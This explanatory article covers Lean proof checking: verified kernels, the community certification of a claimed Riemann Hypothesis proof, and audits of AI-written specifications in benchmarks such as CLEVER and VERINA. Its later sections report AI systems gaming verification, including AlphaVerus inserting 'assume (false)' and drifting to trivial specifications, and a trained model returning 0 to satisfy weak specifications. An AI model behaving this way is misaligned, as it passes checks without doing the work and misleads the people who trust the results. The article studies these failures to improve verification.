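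On 30 July, Breitner began with a more modest idea, a checker that justifies each step in set theory as it goes. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, so he abandoned it. He kept one part as a separate tool, which constructs any inductive type from five basic ones and proves that the resulting rules are correct. This approach is close to what Paulson had recommended. The tool caught both exploits that an OpenAI agent had built on the equality bug.

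Breitner's next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that covers the whole program. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each type stands for a set, and each proof of a proposition stands for a member of that proposition's set. False stands for the empty set, so con-leche can never accept a proof of it.

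The proof rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof, and it does not slow con-leche down. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, using about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. When Alpöge published his Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in November, people used con-leche and other checkers on it.

The reader still has to trust three things. The first is the set theory, whose consistency the proof assumes. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

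The second is the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a bug in Lean's compiler could make it misbehave even though its proof is correct. Breitner used AI to translate it into Rust, then proved with a verification tool called Aeneas that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A proof that passes both is safe unless the Lean and Rust compilers fail in the same way, which de Moura considers very unlikely. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has included con-leche, con-ron, Nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all.

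The third is the proof about con-leche itself, which an AI wrote and the official Lean kernel checked. The circularity is limited because other kernels can check the same proof, and a bug in the official one would matter only if the proof happened to exploit it. But somebody still has to confirm that the theorem, which is itself a formal statement, describes the program people actually run and that "having a model" means what it should. Con-ron relies on the same theorem, so it doesn't protect against a mistake there. Arthur Adjedj is working on simpler kernels for Lean, partly to make such specifications easier to check.

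## The Riemann Hypothesis proof and a statement written before the prover

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Like the Navier–Stokes problem, it carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Alpöge published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no mathematical paper. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, an interactive map of the code, the library has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 modules (Lean files). Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 200 days.

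Alpöge did not claim to understand all of the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes his note, in which he presents a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Business Standard reported that he later wrote that the Lean code "is full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that the 250,000-page length people had quoted for the proof was a joke. Outsiders also had reason to be wary because the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock market debut.

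Even so, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. They didn't need to read its 17 million lines because the formal statement is one line long and other people had written it well before the proof existed.

### Mathlib's statement, clause by clause

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a log of the checks he ran at MIT, Sutherland (2026) quotes Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. The table below gives the definition clause by clause.

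The Riemann zeta function ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + … when s is a complex number with real part above 1. Mathematicians extend the function to every other complex number except 1, in the only way that keeps it differentiable. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the extended function, the points where it equals 0.

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
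| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if ζ(s) = 0, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½. |

The function ζ is 0 at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the "trivial" zeros. This follows from an equation Riemann proved relating ζ(s) to ζ(1 − s). Their real parts are not ½, so without the clause excluding them the statement would be false, and a prover could refute it with s = −2. The formula has n + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0.

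The clause about s = 1 deals with a Lean convention. At 1 the sum becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit, and the extended function has no value there. Mathlib's version still returns a value at 1, just as its division returns a value when the divisor is zero. The value is about −0.98, so 1 is not a zero and the clause makes no difference. If the value were 0, the statement would be false without the clause, because 1 would count as a zero with real part 1. With the clause, readers don't need to look up the value.

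The statement also avoids the natural-number traps. Lean converts n to a complex number before multiplying, so −2(n + 1) is negative. Since the real part of s is a real number, 1 / 2 means one half rather than 0.

Many textbooks word the hypothesis differently and consider only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. *Riemann Hypothesis in Lean*, an older formalization by Gomes and Kontorovich, does the same, and it replaces ζ with a related function, 1 − 1/2^s + 1/3^s − …, which has the same zeros in that region. The two wordings are equivalent because mathematicians have long known that every zero of ζ outside the region is trivial.

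### Testing the definition by its consequences

*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that formalized this part of number theory for Mathlib, including the statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. The first version appeared in March 2025, 20 months before Alpöge's release. Mathlib's maintainers have checked the statement, and it had already been adopted in a problem list from the American Institute of Mathematics.

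A one-line statement can still be wrong because of a mistake in the definitions it relies on. Mathlib builds ζ from several layers of other functions, because the sum above has no value at the points the hypothesis is about. Few people could find an error in those layers by reading them, and it is easier to test what the definition implies.

By a theorem of complex analysis, two facts determine ζ everywhere except at 1. It equals the sum wherever the real part of s is above 1, and it is differentiable at every point other than 1. Mathlib contains proofs of both facts, so a reader who trusts the kernel can ignore how Mathlib constructs the function.

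Loeffler and Stoll's project provided another test by proving Dirichlet's theorem, which says that a sequence that goes up in equal steps, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, contains infinitely many primes if the first number and the step have no common factor. The proof uses Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives of ζ, and would probably have failed if their definitions had been badly wrong. But this test is weaker because the usual proof depends on how these functions behave near s = 1, and the Riemann Hypothesis is about zeros elsewhere.

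A definition can also be tested with statements that mathematicians have proved equivalent to the hypothesis. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, Sutherland checked whether Alpöge's proof could be used to prove such statements. One well-known equivalent is an inequality found by Jeffrey Lagarias:

σ(n) ≤ H_n + exp(H_n) · log(H_n) for every whole number n ≥ 1

Here σ(n) is the sum of the divisors of n, and H_n is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For n = 12, the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.3. The Riemann Hypothesis is true if and only if the inequality holds for every n. Morrison's *Lagarias criterion is equivalent to RH* sets the proof of this equivalence as a Lean challenge, using Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Nobody had solved it by May 2026.

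The inequality involves no complex numbers, so it is much easier to check for faithfulness than a definition of ζ. If someone derives it in Lean from Alpöge's theorem, the Riemann Hypothesis follows by Lagarias's published proof, even if Mathlib's definition of ζ is wrong. A Lean proof that the inequality implies Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis would be informative only if it didn't use Alpöge's theorem, because any proposition trivially implies a statement that has already been proved.

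### The four criteria

The certification in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies the four questions that Kevin Buzzard published on the Xena blog on 12 November, eight days before the release.

| Criterion | How a proof could fail it | Evidence for Alpöge's proof |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | It has the right name but a different meaning | The statement comes from Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
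| The code compiles | It contains errors, or nobody else can build it | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same export file |
| The code proves that statement | The final theorem is about something else | Two tools matched it to a separate file |
| The proof is valid | It exploits a bug in the checker | Several checkers accepted it |

Buzzard illustrates the first criterion with a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which a^n + b^n ≠ c^n for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false because a, b and c can all be 0. A Lean expert would see the mistake immediately, and no prover could prove the statement.

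The second criterion is hard to meet for very large proofs. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

### Matching the theorem to the statement

The third criterion is harder to check than it looks. Suppose Alpöge's library had defined its own function called riemannZeta that always returns 1. That function has no zeros, so the claim that all its zeros have real part ½ would be vacuously true, yet the last line of the library could have looked the same.

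Statement matching rules this out in five steps:

1. Someone other than the prover writes a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. It states the theorems to be proved, with a "sorry" in place of each proof. The challenge file for this release has five theorems, one of which is the Riemann Hypothesis.
2. An export program converts both the challenge file and the library into plain data that lists every definition and theorem in the kernel's language. The challenge comes to 351 MB and the library to 61.6 GB. The data cannot run as a program, so malicious code in the library cannot interfere with the later steps.
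3. The matching tool finds each theorem in both exports and compares the two statements. It then compares every definition that the statements use, and every definition that those use in turn. A fake riemannZeta would fail at this point.
4. The tool checks that the proofs in the library use only the permitted axioms, which here are Lean's three standard ones. An unfinished proof would fail here.
5. One or more kernels check the proofs.

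Comparator performs the whole procedure. Con-leche, the checker with a soundness proof, has a compare mode that does the matching with separately written code. On the evening of the release, Sutherland reported that con-leche had matched all five theorems. The proof had passed Comparator's matching and axiom check, but Comparator's kernels were still running. The two tools are not fully independent, because Comparator comes from the Lean FRO, where con-leche's author works.

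Sutherland also compared the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in his build with the official copies and found them identical byte for byte, so the release couldn't have passed by using an altered Mathlib.

For the fourth criterion, he ran several checkers. Nanoda accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes on 80 threads, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Lean4lean accepted every module, although five needed a higher step limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that come with Lean 4.36.0 could not process the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types, which does not indicate an error in the proof. A newer con-leche accepted it.

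The communities wrote on 21 November that Lean's official kernel had checked the exported proof. But according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, two of Sutherland's runs with that kernel were still unfinished a day later. Someone else's run may have finished first, and the kernel had already accepted each module separately.

Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the prover's own company, Anthropic. People don't have to rely on his word for the results, though, because he published the exported files, their digital fingerprints and the commands, and anyone with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the main check. IlSoftware.it's *Una delle prove matematiche più importanti di sempre passa il controllo di* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately compiled all the modules and ran Nanoda. According to Xataka,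 Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of something being amiss was "approximately zero".

### Why the statement needed so much checking

When a prover appears to solve a problem this hard, an error in the formal statement is a serious possibility. Suppose someone had put the chance that Mathlib's statement was wrong at 1 in 1,000, and that a prover had a 50% chance of proving a wrong statement but a 1 in 1,000 chance of proving the right one. By the formula used for the Erdős problems, an accepted proof would raise the chance that the statement was wrong to about 1 in 3.

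The figures are only illustrative, but they show why expert review may not be enough for a famous open problem. The tests of Mathlib's definition matter because they greatly reduce the initial 1 in 1,000. The length of the proof is also mildly reassuring, since a mistake in a statement usually allows a short proof.

### Who should write the statement?

Loeffler and Stoll wrote the formal statement before Alpöge's proof existed, so they could not have adjusted it to suit the proof. They could still have made a mistake, but an accidental mistake can make a statement easier to prove, harder to prove, or false. A formalizer who knows what the prover can prove may unintentionally favor statements it can prove, so the risk depends on who writes the formal statement and when.

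| Who writes the statement | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Other people, before the proof | The Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib | An accidental error that makes the statement easier |
| People preparing a test | AlphaProof at the 2024 Olympiad | Choices that help the system under test |
| A different AI | ChatGPT as formalizer, Aristotle as prover | An error that both models have learned |
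| The prover | Some of OpenAI's mathematics results | A statement that fits the available proof |

Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is a second example of a proof whose statement other people had already written. The statement was in Mathlib, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote the proof largely autonomously over 11 days. A statement written earlier by other people can still contain an honest mistake, and the risk of proving a faulty statement grows if the prover can choose its target. A prover that can try thousands of published statements will tend to succeed on the faulty ones, as happened with the Erdős problems. Alpöge and Claude were working on one particular problem, whose statement had received far more attention than most.

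**A statement written for a test.** Nature Asia's *人工知能:数学競技でメダル級のAIシステム* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and its geometry system AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the standard of a silver medallist. People translated the problems into Lean for AlphaProof by hand. A formalizer who wants the system to do well can help it without being dishonest, for example by turning geometry into algebra, as in the parabola problem in miniF2F. Publishing the formal statements is a good safeguard because anyone can compare them with the official problems.

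AlphaProof's training, by contrast, used 80 million statements that DeepMind had produced by autoformalization, more than anyone could have checked. Misformalizations do less harm in training than in an answer someone relies on, because a distorted problem still gives the prover practice.

Someone without a formal statement could ask ChatGPT to write one and Aristotle to prove it. This removes the most direct conflict of interest, because ChatGPT is not rewarded for making the statement easy to prove. The conflict returns if developers reward the model that writes the statement whenever the prover succeeds.

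Shared training data is harder to avoid. Both models will have learned from Mathlib and from many of the same textbooks and public Lean projects, including some with faulty statements. If both misinterpret a problem in the same way, the prover is unlikely to detect the error in the statement, even when the proof is suspiciously easy.

Boris Alexeev, who ran Aristotle on Erdős problem 124, also solved an Erdős problem with a $1,000 prize with his co-author Mixon. In a talk in May 2026, de Moura quoted their description of the work: "We used ChatGPT to vibe code a Lean proof." This is a safe way to produce a proof, since the kernel checks it, but it would be a risky way to produce the formal statement unless someone who understood the problem read the result.

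**A statement written by the prover.** The prover can choose a statement it is able to prove and present the proof as the answer. This need not involve deception. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard suspects that it published some formalizations before they were complete.

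An earlier attempt to prove the Riemann Hypothesis shows a cruder version of the problem. In April 2025, someone posted a claimed Lean proof and stressed that it contained no "sorry". Loeffler replied in the Zulip Chat Archive that the code was full of added axioms, which let its author skip the hard parts.

Alpöge's release also contains statements of this kind. Besides the Riemann Hypothesis, it proves four propositions that it defines itself, including a generalization to all Dirichlet L-functions. Matching these to the challenge file shows only that the two sets of definitions agree. Someone still has to read the definitions, which is a small job because the challenge file imports only Mathlib. The communities' certification covers only the Riemann Hypothesis.

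Checking a formal statement is much more work when its definitions are also new. The company Axiom has announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The list includes 26 exceptional cases called sporadic groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. The formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

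That is evidence against some mistakes in the definitions, but not all. If a definition described the wrong group, the correct group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no one could prove it. If a definition were too broad, the list would cover extra groups and the theorem would be easier to prove. Known consequences can help with that too. For instance, the smallest sporadic group has 7,920 elements, and a Lean proof that the defined group has exactly that number would rule out many mistakes in its definition.

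A prover that writes the specification for its own program is in the same position, and its specification is harder to check because there is often no published theorem to compare it with.

### Few questions have a statement waiting

The Riemann Hypothesis is unusually easy to state in Lean because Mathlib already had a definition of ζ that people had tested. The Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's problems, is much harder to state because Mathlib lacks some of the necessary definitions. A proposed formal statement for the Formal Conjectures library relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

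Someone with a new question cannot expect to find a vetted statement of it, but may find vetted definitions, so it is worth checking definitions before anyone needs them. Many questions can use the same well-tested definition of ζ, and each may need only another line or two of Lean, which the asker can read.

The arrangement also doesn't explain the proof. ENTER.CO quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who thinks that the proof is "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understands it yet. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Rubinstein has released a draft explanation of the methods, but Business Standard reported on 26 November that a conventional, readable account was still unavailable.

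Alpöge released no paper, so nobody could mistake the Lean check for a check of a written argument. This avoids one problem in the Navier–Stokes case, where OpenAI's paper and its Lean code disagreed in places. The problem may arise later, because any account people write from the Lean code could differ from it and would need its own check.

The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, it will consider awarding the prize only after a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have then passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted the proof. The two-year period had not yet begun, because a Lean library on a personal website does not count as qualifying publication.

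## AI-written programs proved against flawed specifications

In verified code generation, an AI model receives an English description of a program and must write a specification, the program, and a proof that the program meets the specification. A checker confirms the proof. If the specification leaves out part of the description, the program can be wrong even though the proof is valid.

Researchers study this in Lean, Dafny and Verus. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. In both, the programmer supplies hints and an automatic solver fills in most of the proof.

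### Preconditions and postconditions

A specification usually consists of a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which defines how the output must relate to the inputs. A program meets the specification if its output satisfies the postcondition for every input that satisfies the precondition, no matter what it does on other inputs.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 programming problems in Lean, gives the example of removing the element at position k from a list. Positions start at 0, so the precondition is that k is less than the length of the list. The postcondition has three clauses: the output is one element shorter than the input, the elements before position k are unchanged, and each output element from position k onward equals the input element one position later. If a formalizer forgot the clause about length, a program asked to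 remove the element at position 2 from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 could return 1, 2, 4. That output satisfies the other two clauses, even though the 5 is missing.

A specification can be too weak because its postcondition is missing a clause or because its precondition has an extra one. The extra clause excludes inputs that the asker cares about, and the program can then do anything with them. If no input satisfies the precondition, the specification is vacuous and every program meets it.

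### A sorting program that returns an empty list

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and the postcondition says only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is very short because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The table shows what happens as the formalizer adds to the postcondition.

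| Postcondition | A wrong program that meets it | Its output for 3, 1, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Return an empty list | (empty) |
| In order, and as long as the input | Return a list of zeros | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, with the same numbers as the input, ignoring repeats | Sort and drop the repeats | 1, 3 |
| In order, as long as the input, with the same numbers ignoring repeats | Sort, drop the repeats, and fill up with copies of the smallest number | 1, 1, 3 |
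| In order, and a rearrangement of the input | None | – |

"A rearrangement" means that each number occurs as often in the output as in the input. For a list of numbers, only one output satisfies the last postcondition, so a proof that the program meets it shows that the output is correct. If the program sorts records, such as people by age, the same postcondition allows two people of the same age to appear in either order. The asker may or may not care which comes first.

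### Scoring specifications with tests

Tests can expose a weak specification without anyone having to read it. A specification is sound if it accepts every correct output and complete if it rejects every wrong one. (Ye and colleagues use the two words the other way round.) "The output is in order" is a sound specification of sorting, but it is far from complete. A tester collects inputs with outputs known to be right or wrong and checks which outputs the specification accepts. The tester can get wrong outputs by changing correct ones by hand or by running a program with a deliberate mistake.

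*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. The program provably meets all three specifications below, so a verifier cannot distinguish between them, but the tests can.

| Input and wrong output | For non-empty lists, the output is at least as large as every element | Also: the output is an element of the list | Also: the output is −1 for an empty list |
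|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives 14 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives 100 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 gives 3 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Empty list gives 99 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Tests for completeness need a check for soundness, because a specification that no output satisfies would reject every wrong output and get a perfect score. Huang and colleagues used their scores to train models that write specifications for existing programs, and gave credit for rejecting wrong outputs only if the program verified. When they removed the reward for verifying, the model's specifications rejected more wrong outputs, but fewer programs verified than before training.

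Their method also takes the program as the standard of correctness, so a complete specification of a buggy program describes the bug exactly. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how closely a specification fits the code, not whether it captures anyone's intent.

One of their examples shows why comparing a new specification with an existing one can be a poor substitute for testing it. A program searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The specification in the original dataset requires only that the item be in the list if the program returns true, so a program that always returns false satisfies it. This specification rejected 2 of 8 wrong outputs. A model rewarded for writing specifications at least as strong as the original got full credit for one that rejected 5 of the 8. That specification added the missing direction ("if the item is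 there, return true") but only for the first position in the list. The model trained on test scores wrote a specification that covered both directions for every position and rejected all eight.

Scores are still low on harder programs. On a set of 232 Dafny programs derived from programming contests, the best of the small trained models wrote specifications and annotations that verified 10.4% of the time, and its specifications rejected 24.3% of the wrong outputs. GPT-5.1 scored 11.1% and 19.6%. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a benchmark for specifications of Rust programs, also found that models did worse on harder problems, and that newer models still wrote some specifications that accept wrong answers and others that reject valid ones. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote an overcomplicated postcondition that rejects valid answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the same problem with a simpler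 one.

### An audit of CLEVER

CLEVER is another Lean benchmark. Its 161 problems come from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and each has a human-written reference specification. A system must write its own specification from the description and prove it equivalent to the reference. It must then write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. A trivial specification doesn't help, because the system could not prove it equivalent to a sound reference. But the scoring works only if the references are right, and Sosso, Arora and Spitters (*Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, 2026) found faults in 80 of them.

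They gave the problems to three AI agents, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Each agent could run Lean, read its error messages and search Mathlib. An agent that failed to prove two specifications equivalent had to say whether it had simply not found a proof, whether one of the specifications contradicted the description, or whether both were reasonable readings of it. It had to support either of the last two answers with an argument or a counterexample.

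Sosso and colleagues combined Claude's answers from three rounds, each with different instructions, and read through its work. They then sent the findings to the CLEVER team, who reviewed and accepted every one. GPT-5.4 and Kimi, working separately, between them found the reference at fault in 77 of the 81 problems where Claude had found a fault in the reference or in a definition it uses.

The true number of faulty references could be higher than 80, since the CLEVER team reviewed only the findings sent to them, so any error Claude overlooked would remain. It could also be lower, because one counted fault is debatable. Problem 27 is to swap upper and lower case in a text, but its reference requires only that each output letter have the opposite case, not that it be the same letter. Sosso and colleagues count this as a fault, although elsewhere in the paper they call it a defensible reading.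 Counting it seems right, because the reference would let a program turn "Hello" into "xYYYY".

Testing had found far fewer of these faults. Sosso and colleagues mention an earlier project that tested CLEVER's specifications automatically and flagged 18 problems.

### What was wrong with the specifications

The faults fall into twelve types. The first eight rows are hazards of writing in Lean and affect 48 of the 80 problems. The last four are mistakes about the task itself and affect 34. Two problems have one fault from each group.

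| Fault | Problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" in place of "if … then" | 15 | No output is acceptable when the modulus is 0 |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | A program that always returns −1 meets the specification |
| "For every" covers impossible cases | 7 | The output must beat paths of the wrong length, so none is acceptable |
| Natural-number subtraction or division | 4 | A negative score becomes 0 |
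| Reading past the end of a list or text | 4 | The first letter of an empty text counts as "A", a vowel |
| Mixed-up number types | 3 | The output's length must equal a negative number |
| An "or" that is always true | 3 | The output need not be the longest text in the list |
| A "there exists" that is always true | 2 | An empty list is always acceptable |
| Wrong interpretation | 21 | Asks for the smallest prime instead of the largest |
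| Missing constraint | 8 | A binary number may contain digits other than 0 and 1 |
| Missing edge case | 4 | Puts a separator after the only element of a list |
| Constraint too tight | 2 | Demands more precision than two decimal places allow |

The most common Lean fault is writing "and" where "if" was meant. In the problem about a modulus, the formalizer meant "if p is positive, the result is the remainder after division by p" but wrote "p is positive, and the result is the remainder". The two agree whenever p is positive. When p is 0, the intended version accepts any output, but the version in CLEVER accepts none.

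Missing parentheses are harder to see, because a reader may group the symbols differently from Lean. Suppose the formalizer means "if the list is not empty, then (the program returns true exactly when C holds)" but leaves out the parentheses. Lean binds "if … then" more tightly than "exactly when", so it parses the statement as "(if the list is not empty, then the program returns true) exactly when C holds". For an empty list, the part in parentheses is automatically true, so the statement requires C to hold. If C is false for the empty list, no program can meet the specification. Problem 154 has a fault of this kind.

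Claude made different mistakes in its own specifications. It rarely fell into the Lean traps, and before the researchers gave it written guidelines, it mostly left out constraints. After it received the guidelines, the number of its specifications found faulty by comparison with the reference dropped from ten to two.

A specification that is impossible to meet does little harm, because the user gets no proof and starts looking for the reason. One that is too weak is worse, because the prover can succeed. Of the 81 problems with a faulty reference or definition, Claude proved programs correct against the specifications for 34, GPT-5.4 for 33 and Kimi for 24. Claude succeeded on 13 of the 17 problems where the type of fault suggested that the specification was too weak, compared with 21 of the other 64. These proofs are valid, but they don't show that the programs do what the descriptions require,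 although some may well do so.

### Two specifications with the same mistake

An equivalence proof shows that two specifications accept the same programs. If both contain the same mistake, they are still equivalent. In the audit, the agents proved an equivalence with a faulty reference or definition seven times, in three ways.

- **The same mistake twice.** In three cases, the agent repeated the mistake in the reference. One of these problems is to decide whether all the keys in a dictionary are lower case or all are upper case. The reference tests whether converting a key to lower case, or to upper case, changes it. A key made of digits passes both tests, because neither conversion changes it. GPT-5.4's first specification had the same hole. It was exposed only in a later round, when the agent also received test cases.
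- **An inherited definition.** In two cases, the agents used a helper definition that CLEVER supplies for problem 160, where division by zero returns no value and the rest of the specification doesn't allow for that. Both specifications inherited the error.
- **Two impossible specifications.** In the other two cases, no program could meet either specification, so it was trivially true that the same programs met both.

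The third case comes from the form of CLEVER's equivalence theorem. For a program f and an input x, write P(f, x) if f behaves on x as the first specification requires, and Q(f, x) for the second. The theorem is:

for every f: (P(f, x) for every x) if and only if (Q(f, x) for every x)

Suppose P asks for a list sorted upwards and Q for a list sorted downwards, and both contain a contradictory clause about the empty list. No program satisfies either specification on every input, so both sides of the equivalence are false for every f and the theorem holds. Sosso and colleagues recommend comparing P and Q on each input separately. The equivalence would then fail on the list 1, 2, because P requires 1, 2 and Q requires 2, 1. Another safeguard is to require, for each specification, a program that provably meets it. Neither safeguard would catch the dictionary error, because both specifications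 shared it and a program can satisfy the flawed requirement.

When the agents wrote programs and tried to prove them against their own specifications, they found that some of the specifications were contradictory or too loose. The equivalence proof, which compared the specifications with the reference, had not revealed these flaws.

The equivalence test also rejected many specifications that were probably fine. Over all three rounds, Claude wrote a specification that it judged to be a reasonable reading of the description for 159 of the 161 problems, but proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. Most of the difference comes from faulty references. In 13 problems the reference was sound but was based on a different reading of the description. One of these asks for a root of a polynomial of odd degree. The agents' specifications required an exact root, as the description does, while the reference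 accepts an approximate one. The exact version is impossible, because CLEVER requires the answer to be a fraction and x³ + 2 has no root that is a fraction. When asked for every reasonable reading of the unmatched problems, Claude produced 290 specifications for 105 problems, and only 15 of them matched.

### How well current systems do

When Ye and colleagues published Verina, OpenAI's o3 wrote correct programs for 72.6% of the problems and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues later had newer models write programs for Verina's reference specifications and prove those programs correct. The table compares their results with those of the audit and of an earlier experiment by the same group.

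| Benchmark | System | Task | Success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verina | o3 | Specification, program and proof | 3.2% | Ye and colleagues |
| Verina | Claude Opus 4.6 | Program and proof | 29 of 189 (15%) | Amrollahi and colleagues |
| Verina | GPT-5.1 | Program and proof | 35 of 189 (19%) | Amrollahi and colleagues |
| Verina, without faulty problems | Numina-Lean-Agent with Claude Opus 4.5 | Proof only | 159 of 183 (87%) | Sosso and colleagues |
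| CLEVER | Best systems in the original paper | Specification, program and both proofs | 1 of 161 (0.6%) | Sosso and colleagues |
| CLEVER | Claude Opus 4.6 | Specification, program and both proofs | 59 of 161 (37%) | Sosso and colleagues |
| CLEVER, without faulty problems | GPT-5.4 | Program and proof | 72 of 78 (92%) | Sosso and colleagues |

The gap between 15% and 87% on Verina reflects differences in set-up more than differences between the models. Amrollahi and colleagues let the model try each proof up to 50 times and showed it Lean's error messages, but gave it no other tools. The Numina agent could search Mathlib and plan its work, and it only had to prove existing programs correct. With Opus 4.6, another 113 programs passed every test, but no proof or counterexample was found for them, so nobody knows whether they are correct.

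GPT-5.4's 92% is more relevant to someone who has a good specification and needs a short program. For such problems, the proof is no longer the main obstacle. All these systems are older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so current rates are probably higher. In the earlier experiment, the provers also found errors in 6 of Verina's problems, even though at least two people had reviewed each problem.

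### Models that drift towards trivial specifications

Learning from its own successful proofs can push a system toward weak specifications, because they are easier to satisfy. Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) saw this happen in *AlphaVerus*. Their system translated Dafny programs into Rust with Verus, and the model wrote the specification, the program and the proof. Translations that passed the verifier became examples for the next round.

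In a trial on 100 programs without any further checks, the model began using the statement "assume (false)", which programmers use for debugging. It makes the verifier assume a contradiction, so any program passes. At first only one translation used it, but the model was then shown that translation as an example of success and soon used the statement everywhere. When the researchers blocked it, the model switched to trivial specifications and to rarer debugging statements, such as one that permits infinite loops.

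AlphaVerus therefore has three filters:

1. A list of rules rejects "assume (false)", similar statements and trivial preconditions.
2. A language model compares each translation with the original Dafny program and rejects it if the specification or the algorithm doesn't match.
3. Another model sees only the specification and tries to meet it with a simple program, such as one that returns an empty array. If the verifier accepts any of its 32 attempts, the system discards the translation.

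The third filter would catch the first two sorting specifications in the table above, since an empty list and a list of zeros are obvious things to try. It might miss the next two. Dropping repeats from a sorted list takes a real sorting program and a real proof, and a model searching for easy solutions may not find it. With all three filters, the system translated about 45% of 562 programs, though no one has proved those specifications are faithful.

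A model can also exploit weak specifications that other people supply. For the MIT thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model to write Dafny programs for given specifications and rewarded it when the programs verified. Its average reward on problems held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581, out of a maximum of 1. Tan then examined the model's programs. For a contest problem about packing cowbells, the specification required only that the result be at least 0, and the model's program returned 0.

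For another problem, the specification required the result to equal the output of a function that computes the remaining area of a farm. The specification included the function's code, so the model simply called the function. Tan counts both cases as "specification hacking", but the farm program, unlike the cowbell program, still gives an asker the right answer if the function is correct. It is a failure only as a training exercise. Tan inspected only five problems this way, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from exploiting weak specifications.

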